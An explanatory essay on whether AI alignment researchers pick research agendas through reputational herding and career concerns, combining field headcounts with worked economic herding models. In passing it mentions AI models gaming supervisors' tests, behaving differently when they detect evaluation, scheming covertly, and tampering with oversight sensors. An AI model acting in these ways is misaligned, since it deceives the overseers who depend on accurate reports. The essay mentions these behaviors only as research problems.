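# Reputational herding and career concerns in alignment researchers' choice of agendas

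## Alignment agendas and who hires and funds the people who work on them

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check by hand. The field is young and has no settled theory, and its members disagree about which problems matter most. They work in separate agendas, which are lines of research that each have their own problem, methods and account of how success would make AI safer. A newcomer has to pick one, usually early and with little evidence about which will succeed.

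Economists call it reputational herding when people go against their own information and copy others to protect their reputation for ability. Copying offers this protection because a failure shared with everyone else looks like bad luck rather than the incompetence suggested by failing alone. It is an open question whether alignment researchers do this when they choose an agenda and, if so, how much of the field's current mix of agendas it explains.

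### Five agendas

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a trained model. They try to work out the algorithms it has learned, for instance by splitting its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) into features that a person can name. Evaluations, or evals, test what a model can do and what it tends to do. For example, they measure how long a software task it can finish alone, or whether its behavior changes when it detects a test.

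Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the AI company's alignment team, compares this to a student who is cleverer than the teacher setting the tests. The student may learn to give answers that earn high marks while knowing they are flawed. One line of work trains a strong model on a weaker model's judgments and measures whether the strong model becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

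A model may give an answer that differs from what it internally represents as true. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge try to read that internal representation directly from the model's activations, so that a supervisor can catch a false answer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists this work as "extracting latent knowledge".

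Agent foundations is the most theoretical of the five agendas. Its researchers look for exact definitions of concepts like agency, optimization and abstraction, and for proofs about them. For example, they study when a system that rewrites its own code would keep its original goals.

### From a first course to a job

In 2026, people usually enter alignment research by taking a course and then a fellowship of about three months. The course may be a reading program or a technical bootcamp such as ARENA, which teaches engineers the skills for alignment work in four to five weeks. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide to the field for outsiders, lists the main fellowships as LASR Labs in London (13 weeks), ERA in Cambridge (10 weeks) and Astra in Berkeley (five months). The selective full-time fellowships reject at least 90% of applicants.

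The largest and best-known alignment fellowship is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which by early 2026 had taken in 446 fellows over four years and paired them with more than 100 mentors. Its summer 2026 program ran for 12 weeks and gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS then added a ten-week autumn cohort as part of a move to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). Applicants choose among research tracks, each with a page describing its agenda and mentors. They therefore make much of their choice of agenda before the fellowship begins, and their options depend on who is willing to mentor.

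After the extension or a short grant from a charitable fund, the next step is a post at an AI company, a nonprofit, a government institute or a university. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but competition for those posts is likely to be stiff. An estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, several times the number then thought to hold technical jobs at the field's own organizations. People who already have their own long-term agenda can also take a newer route, a MATS residency, which cleverhack lists as lasting 6 to 24 months, with a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 and up to 30 places a year.

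Each step in an alignment researcher's career depends on the judgment of an evaluator, such as a mentor, hiring manager, grantmaker, or reviewer. Evaluators often have only a few months of work to go on, and a researcher who knows this may choose projects with their reaction in mind. Economists call this effect "career concerns", meaning that people act differently now because they want future employers and funders to think they are capable.

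### Who pays

The biggest companies with alignment teams are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Arb Research lists separate teams for interpretability, alignment evaluations and scalable oversight at Anthropic, and for interpretability and oversight at Google DeepMind. Arb estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five large AI companies it compares: these three, Meta and xAI.

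Outside the companies, METR and Apollo Research specialize in evaluations, as does much of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had roughly 50 technical staff in 2025. Redwood Research works on control, meaning ways to get useful work safely out of models that might be misaligned. Goodfire, a startup, works on interpretability. University groups at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere take doctoral students. Far fewer places hire people to work on agent foundations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years the best-known employer in that area, ended its work there in 2024 and turned to advocacy. A few very small groups remain, such as Dovetail Research.

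Companies pay for their own research. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences are smaller. Public money comes from the AI Security Institute and from ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. Only some 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants as their job. If these grantmakers have similar preferences, applicants have reason to learn them. But unusual theoretical work does get funded. About three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which attempts a mathematical theory of agents, and Arb names four funders for it, including Coefficient Giving.

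### How many people work on what

Estimates of the field's size depend on what one counts. About 70 organizations that do technical AI safety work had roughly 600 full-time equivalent staff in September 2025, compared with about 300 in 2022. Policy, governance and advocacy add another 500. "AI safety" is a wider label than alignment and includes work such as security against misuse, but hardly anyone counts alignment alone. The figures are based on organizations' websites and guesswork, and they omit academics who do safety research without calling it that. A looser definition would include the ordinary adjustment of models' behavior after their main training, which most of the industry pays for and which Arb guesses more than 500 people work on.

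Sorted by their organization's main activity, about 120 people fall under interpretability, 100 under evaluations and 8 under agent foundations. This count is crude because each organization gets a single label, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability, whatever they work on. Arb's estimates cover each agenda separately, so they are more detailed, but they are no less rough.

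| Line of research | Estimated full-time equivalents, 2025 (Arb Research) |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: reverse engineering of models | 100–200 |
| Interpretability: sparse coding (splitting activations into features) | 50–100 |
| Evaluations of capabilities | 100+ |
| Evaluations for scheming (covert pursuit of a model's own goals) | 30–60 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
| Scalable oversight: weak models supervising strong ones | 2–20 |
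| Theory close to agent foundations: natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Theory close to agent foundations: self-modifying agents | 1–10 |

Arb gives no figure for agent foundations. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and the rows cannot be summed to a total because many researchers appear under several headings. The reviewers also acknowledge that they mostly catch work on problems that one can already write a paper about. The survey would therefore tend to overlook early and hard-to-judge work, which is also the work that career concerns might discourage, so its bias could be mistaken for an effect of those concerns.

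*Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. In 2025, 32.5% of safety papers were on interpretability and understanding models, and 0.6% were on agent foundations. In a similar count, about 8% of the papers accepted at two of the largest machine-learning conferences in 2026 were on safety.

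I would not read the gap between 32.5% and 0.6% as a division of labor among alignment researchers.

Counts of conference papers leave out forum posts, which make up several of the ten outputs that Arb lists for agent foundations. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a traceable link to a known safety organization, fellowship or funder. The conference figures therefore describe machine-learning academics in general more than people whose careers include places like MATS. Still, in every count, many people work on interpretability and evaluations, and very few on agent foundations.

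### Four reasons to choose the same agenda

The alignment problem may warrant having many researchers on one agenda, but counting them doesn't show whether it does. A hypothetical researcher, Ruth, has finished a fellowship and has two offers, one to work on interpretability and one to work on agent foundations. Her reading has left her leaning toward agent foundations, but she chooses interpretability.

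Perhaps Ruth came across a new result. One team had hidden a goal in a model, a second team found it with interpretability tools, and she thought the experiment was strong enough to change her mind. Her friends read the same paper and drew the same conclusion. In that case, they agree because they saw the same good evidence, not because they copied each other.

Or there was no such paper, and Ruth chose interpretability because eight of the ten people in her cohort had, and she assumed they knew something. This is an information cascade, in which people copy others because those choices seem better evidence than what they know themselves. They aren't thinking about their reputations, and Ruth would choose the same agenda if nobody ever learned of it. Her inference can still be badly wrong, because the last few of the eight may have reasoned the same way, in which case their choices are much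 weaker evidence than she supposes.

Reputational herding occurs only when researchers expect others to judge their choices. Suppose Ruth has taken her cohort's choices into account and still thinks agent foundations is the better bet, but expects a hiring manager to review her record in a year. The manager has seen many interpretability projects fail and would attribute another failure to the difficulty of the problem, but may blame Ruth if a lone project on the theory of agency fails. She therefore joins her cohort in working on interpretability, though she would choose agent foundations if she could hide her choice from every future evaluator.

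The plainest reason for Ruth to choose interpretability is its direct rewards. That offer comes with an experienced mentor, a computing budget and a year's pay, while the other comes with three months' money and no supervisor. She might take the better offer even if evaluators would think equally well of her either way. But the supply of mentors and money depends partly on earlier choices. An agenda that drew many people five years ago has many mentors today, so an early lead can last even if no one is herding now.

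Career concerns can also influence Ruth's choice of agenda when there is no crowd to follow. A hiring manager can try out a working interpretability tool in an afternoon, whereas a specialist may need weeks to assess a new definition of agency. Interpretability is in that respect easily judged work, meaning that an evaluator can quickly assess its quality from its outputs. Ruth might prefer it for that reason even if no one else in her cohort did, in which case career concerns would distort her choice without any herding.

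All these versions of Ruth look identical in a table of headcounts. Telling them apart would require knowing what she believed before she chose, or changing one condition while holding the rest fixed, for example by offering her the same pay and supervision for either project.

People explain how researchers are distributed across alignment agendas in three ways. Some think career incentives pull researchers toward conventional, easily judged work and away from problems that may matter more. Others think researchers cluster on popular problems because those are the ones that allow progress. Still others argue that careers reward being different, because a newcomer who does what hundreds of others are doing is hard to notice. If that incentive were strong enough, it would produce anti-herding, in which people depart from the crowd even when their own information favors the crowd's choice,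 because standing out raises their reputation or reward.

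## How concern for reputation makes people copy each other

The best-known remark about failing along with everyone else is the economist John Maynard Keynes's, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He drew this lesson from investors who buy shares for what a business will earn over many years, while most professionals try to guess what the market will pay in three months. He thought these long-term investors attract the most criticism wherever a committee, board or bank manages the money. Success only convinces people that they are reckless, and they get little sympathy if they fail early, which is likely.

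Keynes did not explain why a sensible committee would behave this way. If its members want investors with good judgment, they should prefer someone who was right alone to someone who was wrong with everybody else. Later economists found that even unprejudiced evaluators can penalize unconventional choices, because they draw correct inferences about ability. Their models don't quite support Keynes's wording, but they do explain why copying others can help an investor's reputation.

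### Career concerns without a crowd

The standard model of career concerns comes from Holmström (1999), *Managerial Incentive Problems*. A manager's output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. Neither the employers nor the manager knows how talented the manager is. Employers pay in advance what they expect the year's output to be, so a good year raises next year's pay even though the contract contains no bonus. The manager therefore works hard in order to look talented. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, so it doesn't raise their estimate of the manager's talent. But the manager can't stop, because employers would attribute the drop in output to a lack of talent.

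This pressure is strongest early in a career. Employers' estimate of talent is a weighted average of their previous estimate and the latest output, and the latest output counts for less as the record grows. If one year's output is as informative as everything employers knew at the start, the first year's output makes up half of the new estimate, and the tenth year's only one-eleventh. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, fixed some errors in Holmström's mathematics and found the results qualitatively the same.

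Extra effort may be good for the firm, but the same motive also affects which projects a manager proposes. A manager who is equally likely to be talented or not might have two possible projects, each of which succeeds half the time overall. In the first, talented managers succeed 90% of the time and untalented ones 10%, so a success raises the probability that the manager is talented from 0.5 to 0.9, and a failure lowers it to 0.1. In the second, the success rates are 55% and 45%, so the probability moves only to 0.55 or 0.45. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so managers who dislike risk to their income will prefer the second project, where luck explains most failures, and would prefer even more to propose nothing. The firm, however, cares mainly about what the projects might earn.

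Holmström also considered managers who cannot prove to the firm how promising a project is. In this case, even a manager who doesn't mind risk becomes too cautious, and the only stable result is that nobody invests. So career concerns can distort choices even when there is no one to copy. Other people's choices matter once employers can compare managers.

### Two managers and one project

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may ignore substantial private information and mimic other managers, and that this can be rational for the managers though wasteful for society. Their model has two managers, here called Anna and Ben, who face the same kind of investment. It proceeds in four steps, which Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out in lecture slides:

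1. The state of the world is either good, in which case the investment makes money, or bad, in which case it loses money. Anna and Ben each receive a private signal, favorable or unfavorable. An able manager's signal tends to match the state, while a less able manager's signal is noise. Neither of them knows which type they are.
2. Anna invests or declines.
3. Ben sees what Anna did, but not her signal, and then invests or declines.
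4. Everyone learns the state. Employers then revise the probability that each manager is able. That probability is the manager's reputation, and it is all that Anna and Ben care about.

Another assumption is that two able managers receive the same signal, because they are looking at the same real evidence. They are therefore both right or, when the evidence is misleading, both wrong. Less able managers make errors that are unrelated to anyone else's.

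In this example, an able manager gets a favorable signal with probability 0.8 (p) in the good state and 0.2 (q) in the bad state. A less able manager gets one with probability 0.5 (z) in either state. The two states are equally likely, and each manager is equally likely to be able or not. The figures below are calculated from the model using these numbers, and nobody has measured them in real managers.

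Anna's signal is unfavorable. If she follows it, she will be right with probability 0.65 and her reputation will average 0.50, compared with 0.40 if she goes against it. So she declines, and Ben can work out what she saw.

Ben's own signal is favorable. It cancels Anna's, which leaves him thinking that the two states are equally likely. Suppose for now that employers treat each decision as an honest report of the manager's signal. If Ben invests and the state turns out to be good, employers know that Ben saw a favorable signal, that Anna saw an unfavorable one, and that Ben was right. They then ask how probable that combination was under each possible pairing of abilities:

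| Who is able | Probability of these two signals in the good state |
|---|---|
| Both | 0 (able managers see the same signal) |
| Only Ben | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Only Anna | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The four pairings were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that Ben is able is his share of the total, 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53. He started at 0.50. Being right when Anna was wrong has barely improved his reputation, because the disagreement has ruled out the possibility that both of them are able. The same calculation gives his reputation in the other three cases:

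| Ben's choice | He turns out right | He turns out wrong | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Anna and declines | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Differs from Anna and invests | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Ben does better by copying Anna whether his choice turns out right or wrong, but copying helps him far more when he is wrong, so he copies mostly to avoid failing alone. Succeeding alone (0.53) is still better for him than failing with Anna (0.46), so the model doesn't need Keynes's maxim that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally.

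Ben's caution can cost the firm money. Suppose the investment gains $7 million in the good state and loses $4 million in the bad one. Anna was right to decline, because on her signal alone the investment loses $150,000 on average. Her signal and Ben's together make the two states equally likely, so investing gains $1.5 million on average. A firm that knew what Ben knows would want him to invest, but he declines.

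### Why the copying reveals nothing

Employers can follow Ben's reasoning too. If he would copy Anna whatever his signal was, they learn nothing about it from his copying, so his reputation stays at 0.50 whether declining turns out right or wrong. He loses the chance of reaching 0.65 but no longer risks falling to 0.46.

Copying is still the better choice. If Ben invested, employers would infer that he had seen a favorable signal, and his reputation would average 0.33. Ben therefore copies, employers expect him to, and neither has a reason to change. Economists call this situation an equilibrium. (The mathematics would also allow one in which Ben always does the opposite of Anna, because in the model a choice matters only for what employers read into it. Scharfstein and Stein set such readings aside.)

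A third manager would be in exactly Ben's position, since Ben's choice added nothing to what Anna's had shown, and so would every manager after that. They would all decline. An outsider might mistake a hundred matching decisions for strong evidence, but they reflect only Anna's signal, which is right 65% of the time. If the managers could pool their signals, the able half would stand out because their signals would all match, and the group would be right 80% of the time.

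Strong private evidence could break the pattern. If Ben learned something unusual that employers didn't know about, investing would be better for his reputation than copying only once he was about 92% sure that the state was good.

### When nobody sees the outcome

If employers never learn the state, they can judge Ben only by whether he agreed with Anna. If they treat his choice as an honest report, his reputation is 0.60 when he copies her and 0.33 when he differs, so the advantage of copying grows from 0.22 to 0.27.

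The larger change is that Ben's own view of the investment no longer affects his reputation. When employers eventually see the outcome, a manager with very strong evidence can expect to be proved right. If they never see it, he gets the same reputation for differing whether he is 51% sure or certain, so no amount of private evidence can make differing good for his reputation.

So far, able managers have received the same signal. Suppose instead that everyone's signals are independent, so that, given the true state, employers can't learn anything about one manager's error from another's. Disagreement in itself then no longer counts against Ben. If employers see the outcome, they only need to know whether he was right, and at even odds he averages 0.45 whether he copies or differs.

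If employers don't see the outcome, copying Anna is still better for a manager's reputation. Employers think a manager who copies her is able with probability 0.54, compared with 0.45 for one who doesn't. After Anna declines, they think the state is bad with probability 0.65. An able manager would then see an unfavorable signal 59% of the time and a less able one 50% of the time, so a manager who also declines looks slightly more likely to be able.

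| Signals of able managers | Do employers see the outcome? | Ben copies | Ben differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Shared | No | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Independent | Yes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Independent | No | 0.54 | 0.45 |

In the last row, Anna matters only because she changed employers' opinion of the investment, which a newspaper article could also have done. *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) studies this kind of conformity in managers who care about their firm's current share price. These managers may choose what the stock market already favors over what their own better information suggests. The market's prejudice can survive even when a very large number of well-informed firms face a similar decision.

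### Copying without shared errors

Scharfstein and Stein concluded from the tie at 0.45 that reputational herding requires the errors of able managers to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that the tie is a special case that depends on assuming a manager's signal alone carries no information about the manager's ability. This assumption requires z = αp + (1 − α)q, where α is the initial probability of the good state. With the numbers above, that holds only if α is 0.5.

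If α is 0.4 instead, Anna still follows her signal and declines. Ben's favorable signal cancels hers and returns his estimate to 0.4. With independent signals and a visible outcome, copying now gives him an average reputation of 0.48, and differing gives 0.42. In a long enough line of managers, copying eventually starts even if the initial odds are 50-50. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found copying at 50-50 odds once they added a third signal that carries no information about the investment.

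In their explanation, Anna's choice affects Ben in two ways. First, it changes the odds, and therefore which decision is more likely to look right in the end, whether or not able managers make the same errors. Second, if able managers do make the same errors, agreeing with Anna is itself evidence of ability, which makes copying her even more attractive.

The same effect on the odds produces an information cascade. In simple versions of the two models, managers who care only about reputation make the same choices as investors who care only about profit.

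The two motives lead to different choices when the possible gain and loss are unequal. With α at 0.4 and the same stakes of $7 million and $4 million, investing is worth $400,000 on average after both signals, so an investor who wanted profit would go ahead. Ben declines because the investment will probably fail, and his employers reward him for being right regardless of how much he could have gained. Wanting a reputation for good forecasting therefore discourages long shots, including some that are worth taking.

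In a few settings, managers copy each other only if their signals are correlated. If Anna's and Ben's investments are unrelated, Ben learns nothing about his own prospects from her choice, so without correlated signals he has no reason to copy it. Correlation can also be necessary if Ben privately knows something about his own ability. Suppose the initial odds are even, employers see the outcome, and Ben has had private encouragement about his talent. With independent signals, he keeps copying unless the encouragement puts his chance of being able above 0.55. If able managers share a signal, the threshold is 0.67. A confident manager may therefore decide not to copy, and in some models even a manager with little reason for confidence contradicts the crowd to appear able.

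### Choosing an agenda

Ruth, the hypothetical researcher with offers in interpretability and agent foundations, is in roughly the same position as Ben. The comparison below is an analogy with investment and isn't based on measurements of alignment researchers.

Senior researchers and the company teams that committed to an agenda years ago move first, followed by the earlier fellows who joined them. A newcomer sees their choices before choosing, for instance in the list of research tracks at MATS. The newcomer's signal is a private judgment about which agenda is more promising. It might come from reading, a small experiment or a long conversation with a specialist. Ruth's signal favors agent foundations.

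Ruth's future evaluators play the role of the employers. They know little about her this early in her career, so in Holmström's model each new observation changes their estimate of her ability a great deal. Her choice of agenda may be one of the first things they learn about her.

The good state, for Ruth, is that agent foundations is the better bet for making advanced AI safe. It is hard to say when anyone would find out, because some agendas are meant for AI systems whose work people cannot check, and they can't be properly tested until those systems exist. Even if the systems turned out to be safe, it might not be clear which research had made them so. A hiring manager who reads Ruth's application next year will see papers, code and perhaps a successful test on a small model, none of which will show whether she chose the right agenda.

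Much of alignment research is therefore closer to the rows of the table in which employers never see the outcome. In both rows, copying is better for Ruth's reputation, and the strength of her private evidence makes no difference to how she is judged. If grantmakers already think that interpretability is more promising, choosing it makes her look more able even if nobody has chosen before her. With so few grantmakers in the field, an opinion that most of them share would be hard to avoid.

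Neglected agendas are also harder to evaluate. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, employers learn whether the investment would have succeeded even if both managers declined it, but in research somebody usually has to do the work before anyone can find out. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, describe a model in which everyone can see how the popular project turned out, but the rejected one stays untested and may have been better. If no one in Ruth's cohort works on agent foundations, evaluators will learn very little about its promise from the lack of results, though they may take it as a bad sign.

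The pressure on Ruth to copy others also depends on what evaluators believe about good researchers. A hiring manager who thinks able people converge on the same agenda will count her disagreement against her. The manager may well not believe this in a field whose respected members disagree about which problems matter most. The signals would then be closer to independent, and Ruth would face a smaller penalty for differing, or none.

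### Assumptions that may not hold

Ben cares only about his reputation. Many alignment researchers also care whether AI turns out to be safe, which can be enough to change their decision. In the original example, where employers take choices at face value, investing lowers Ben's reputation by 0.22 on average and gains his firm $1.5 million. He would invest if the firm's gain mattered more to him than the loss of reputation. A researcher with a strong view of which agenda will work has a similar reason to accept a worse reputation. If the evidence is nearly balanced, caring about the result gives little guidance, and career concerns can determine which agenda the researcher chooses. Ruth may also reason that she can't help anyone without a job, and then caring about AI safety would make her care more about what evaluators think.

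The model also gives all managers the same reputation at the start. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a more recent paper that models decisions in firms, predicts that people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a bad outcome. If the same holds in alignment, newcomers would feel the most pressure to herd, and established researchers would be freer to pursue unusual agendas.

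Anna and Ben decide once, in a fixed order, and can only invest or decline, whereas researchers can wait, switch agendas later or spend one day a week on a side project. Economists have criticized models of information cascades on similar grounds. Hirshleifer and Teoh call the fixed order unrealistic for real investments and add that when people can choose their timing, long delays may end in a sudden rush after one firm moves. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that such objections do not destroy the case for herding. Their argument is about information cascades, so it does not establish that reputational herding would survive the same objections.

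Employers in the model see what Ben chose but not why. In practice, alignment researchers often publish their reasoning, and an interviewer can ask for it. Merely reporting that her signal favored agent foundations would not help Ruth, since her choice would reveal that anyway. But a careful argument for the choice would give the interviewer direct evidence of her ability that doesn't depend on whether she agrees with other people. This works only if the interviewer understands the subject well enough to judge the argument.

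Evaluators may also disagree with each other. Ben's employers all share one opinion, but Ruth might find a grantmaker who thinks the field has too little theory. If that grantmaker has enough money, their support could outweigh the doubts of many hiring managers, at least until Ruth needs another job.

Another assumption is that Ben wants to maximize his average reputation. But when fellowships reject most applicants, a reputation for average ability may be worth almost nothing. In the equilibrium where Ben always copies, his reputation stays at 0.50, while succeeding alone would raise it to 0.53. If a post went only to people with reputations above 0.50, he could never get it by copying. This possibility is one reason for the view that careers reward being different.

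Finally, the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model have a single skill, telling good projects from bad ones. Alignment employers also want people who can write code, run experiments and finish papers, and they can see those skills whether or not the agenda was right. A hiring manager who cannot check Ruth's choice of agenda may judge her only on what she produced. Ruth would then have no reputational reason to copy her cohort, though she would still have one to prefer work that is easy to judge.

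## The view that careers push researchers toward easy and legible problems

Some critics think alignment research has grown quickly in the wrong areas. They say its researchers are streetlighting, which means working on a problem because it is tractable when the important problem lies elsewhere. The term comes from the story of a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment theorist John Wentworth (2024) wrote that most AI safety researchers do this, and that he had more or less given up hope that the field would mature and start making rapid progress.

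Wentworth assumes that researchers are streetlighting and doesn't try to prove it. He links to older arguments and says that a full case would run to hundreds of pages. He also apologizes to the researchers he describes, and expects them to find him unfair. He is therefore explaining something that many of his colleagues deny is happening. If they are right, the pressures he describes may still exist but would do much less harm. He grants that his main explanation would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones.

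### Alice, Bob and their funders

That explanation is a story about two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter alignment through a fellowship such as MATS or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge. Bob spends his on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. By the end, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him.

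Everyone in the story acts reasonably on what they can see. Alice is right that she is stuck, and if she had stayed, her funders would have been right that she had produced nothing. The funders can't tell whether Bob's results make humanity any more likely to survive advanced AI, so they judge him by whether he is making progress on something. Some of them may also give visible results too much weight because they are easy to assess, which psychologists call evaluability bias, but Wentworth's story doesn't depend on this bias.

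Differences in funding add up over time. Suppose 100 people enter the field and split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, each choosing the one they believe matters more. Every year, funders renew 80% of the grants for the easy problem and 40% of those for the hard one. After three renewals, about 26 people remain on the easy problem and 3 on the hard one, so 89% of those left work on the easy problem. The renewal rates are invented, but the example shows that a field can narrow this much without anyone changing agendas or knowing what the others chose.

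Wentworth applies the same idea to theories. The head of an AI company, whom he calls Sam, wants to win the race to build AI with general human-level abilities and also needs a safety strategy. He consults two clever people called Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's theory implies that alignment is very hard and that nobody should race. Paul's might permit racing if one reads it generously, so Sam adopts Paul's. The version that spreads through his company is friendlier still to racing than anything Paul believes. (The names match those of OpenAI's Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI.)

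If Sam's company then hires people who find its strategy sensible, its safety staff will sincerely agree with one another. But if an applicant privately sided with Eliezer and kept quiet about it to get the job, career concerns would have changed what that person did.

### Turning away from hard problems

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, because newcomers often drift toward easier problems before any funder has judged them. In his example, Carol has started reading about eliciting latent knowledge when she notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the worst case, nobody could detect the tampering, so researchers couldn't test a fix and try again if it failed. She briefly wonders whether there is a way to manage without accurate sensors. In Wentworth's view, this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere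 to begin and returns to something easier within seconds.

In Wentworth's account, the researcher justifies her easier work only after choosing it. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that her work is only meant for near-term systems, which can then help with the harder problem. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether the easier work helps, because the people around her act as though it does.

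This is difficult to test from outside. A researcher who had thought hard about sensor tampering and concluded that partial progress was the best anyone could do would give the same reasons as Carol. Wentworth says the details of the reasons hardly matter, since a person argued out of one will find another, but that also makes it hard for a researcher with a good reason to prove him wrong. His closest evidence to an experiment comes from a workshop where people had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in one attempt. Participants apparently did what Carol did very reliably, assuming part of the difficulty away and insisting that the level was otherwise impossible. Their careers didn't depend on the game, so if the report is accurate, people avoid hard problems even when their reputations are safe.

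Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He believes that for several years alignment recruited most of its newcomers through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs' members are mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, and he thinks the core problems take roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. Physicists he has met tend to find approaches to those problems quickly. He would recruit more physicists, into a community mostly separate from the current one. He bases this on his own conversations and gives no figures on newcomers' backgrounds or on what physicists went on to produce.

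If he is right about skill, career incentives explain less than the rest of his account suggests. A researcher who can't see how to start on a hard problem would probably still be stuck after ten years of guaranteed pay. Career pressure would then matter mainly for the small number of people who could make progress on hard problems but are working on something else.

### Problems that leaders can see

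Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, worries about a different audience, company leaders and policymakers. He calls a problem legible if they can see and understand it, so that they probably wouldn't deploy an AI system while the problem looked unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, and leaders may well deploy a system without solving it. Dai says legibility is a matter of degree and that he uses two categories for simplicity.

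Work on a legible problem isn't always easy to judge. Company leaders can understand why it would be bad for a model to deceive its supervisors, but a hiring manager may have no quick way to tell whether a proposed remedy would still work on a much more capable model. Conversely, a mathematician might check a short proof about rational agents in an afternoon, while a government minister might not see why it mattered.

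Dai argues that solving legible problems can make things worse. Suppose leaders will deploy a powerful system as soon as problem A looks solved, and they have never heard of problem B. At the current pace, A will take six years to solve and B will take eight, so the system arrives two years before a solution to B. If new researchers help solve A in four years instead, the system arrives four years before a solution to B. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. He thinks the best use of a researcher's time is to make problems like B legible, which would be almost as good as solving them, since leaders would then wait.

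Dai connects this to careers only briefly, saying that problems leaders can't see are also more likely to be invisible to researchers and funders, and so to be neglected. If that is true, a young researcher will find the most mentors and grants for the problems where, by his reasoning, extra work helps least. A commenter on his post adds that once researchers succeed in making a problem legible, they should consider leaving it, because solving it would now bring deployment closer while other problems remain hidden. But their own momentum and their institution's will tend to keep them where they are, and they would be leaving just as other people began to value their expertise.

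The strongest objection to Dai's argument came from a commenter who doubted that leaders would stop for an unsolved problem, even one they knew about. The Pentagon, for example, announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". In the example above, leaders might deploy the system in year five even if A were still unsolved. The new researchers' work on A would then have been worth doing, because the world would face only B instead of both problems.

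Another commenter distrusted any argument that good work is bad because other people will respond badly to it. The reply was that many alignment researchers already accept a similar argument against making AI more capable, since a more capable system also does its damage only if somebody deploys it too soon. Dai himself raises a defense he attributes to Christiano, that working on a legible problem may be a step toward solving a less legible one. People who align today's models may learn things they need to align far more powerful ones. Dai questions how much the later work depends on the earlier work, and asks whether other, less legible problems would be better to aim for.

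Leaders may also notice the problems that matter most. Neglected problems would then often be neglected for good reason, and Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. The commenter who raised this asked for examples of important illegible problems, and Dai, after many such requests, published a list of those he had tried to make more legible over the years. He says that some have become more legible and that others remain obscure to many important groups. His account is some evidence that legibility changes and that early work on an obscure problem can prove useful. It doesn't show how often that happens, or that anyone avoided those problems for career reasons.

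### Money, status and silence

Among writers who hold this view, Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, puts the most weight on reputation. In *What just happened?: Pragmatism and Pessimization* (August 2026), he argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that made today's chatbots possible while describing it as safety research. He uses "pessimization" to mean people producing the opposite of what they say they want.

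One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. He remembers hearing that it counted as alignment work because models that could look things up would be more honest. That argument was enough to bring in several researchers who cared about alignment, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, but did not work on WebGPT, recalls telling the people involved at the time that this was obviously a poor reason for the project.

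Ngo criticizes researchers for accepting arguments loose enough to justify almost anything, though he isn't confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. Nearly any project looks useful in some imagined future, so a researcher can focus on whichever future justifies taking the attractive job. Ngo thinks people want to feel that they are having an impact, and that the biggest opportunities to do so usually come with money, prestige and access to power. He says this was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

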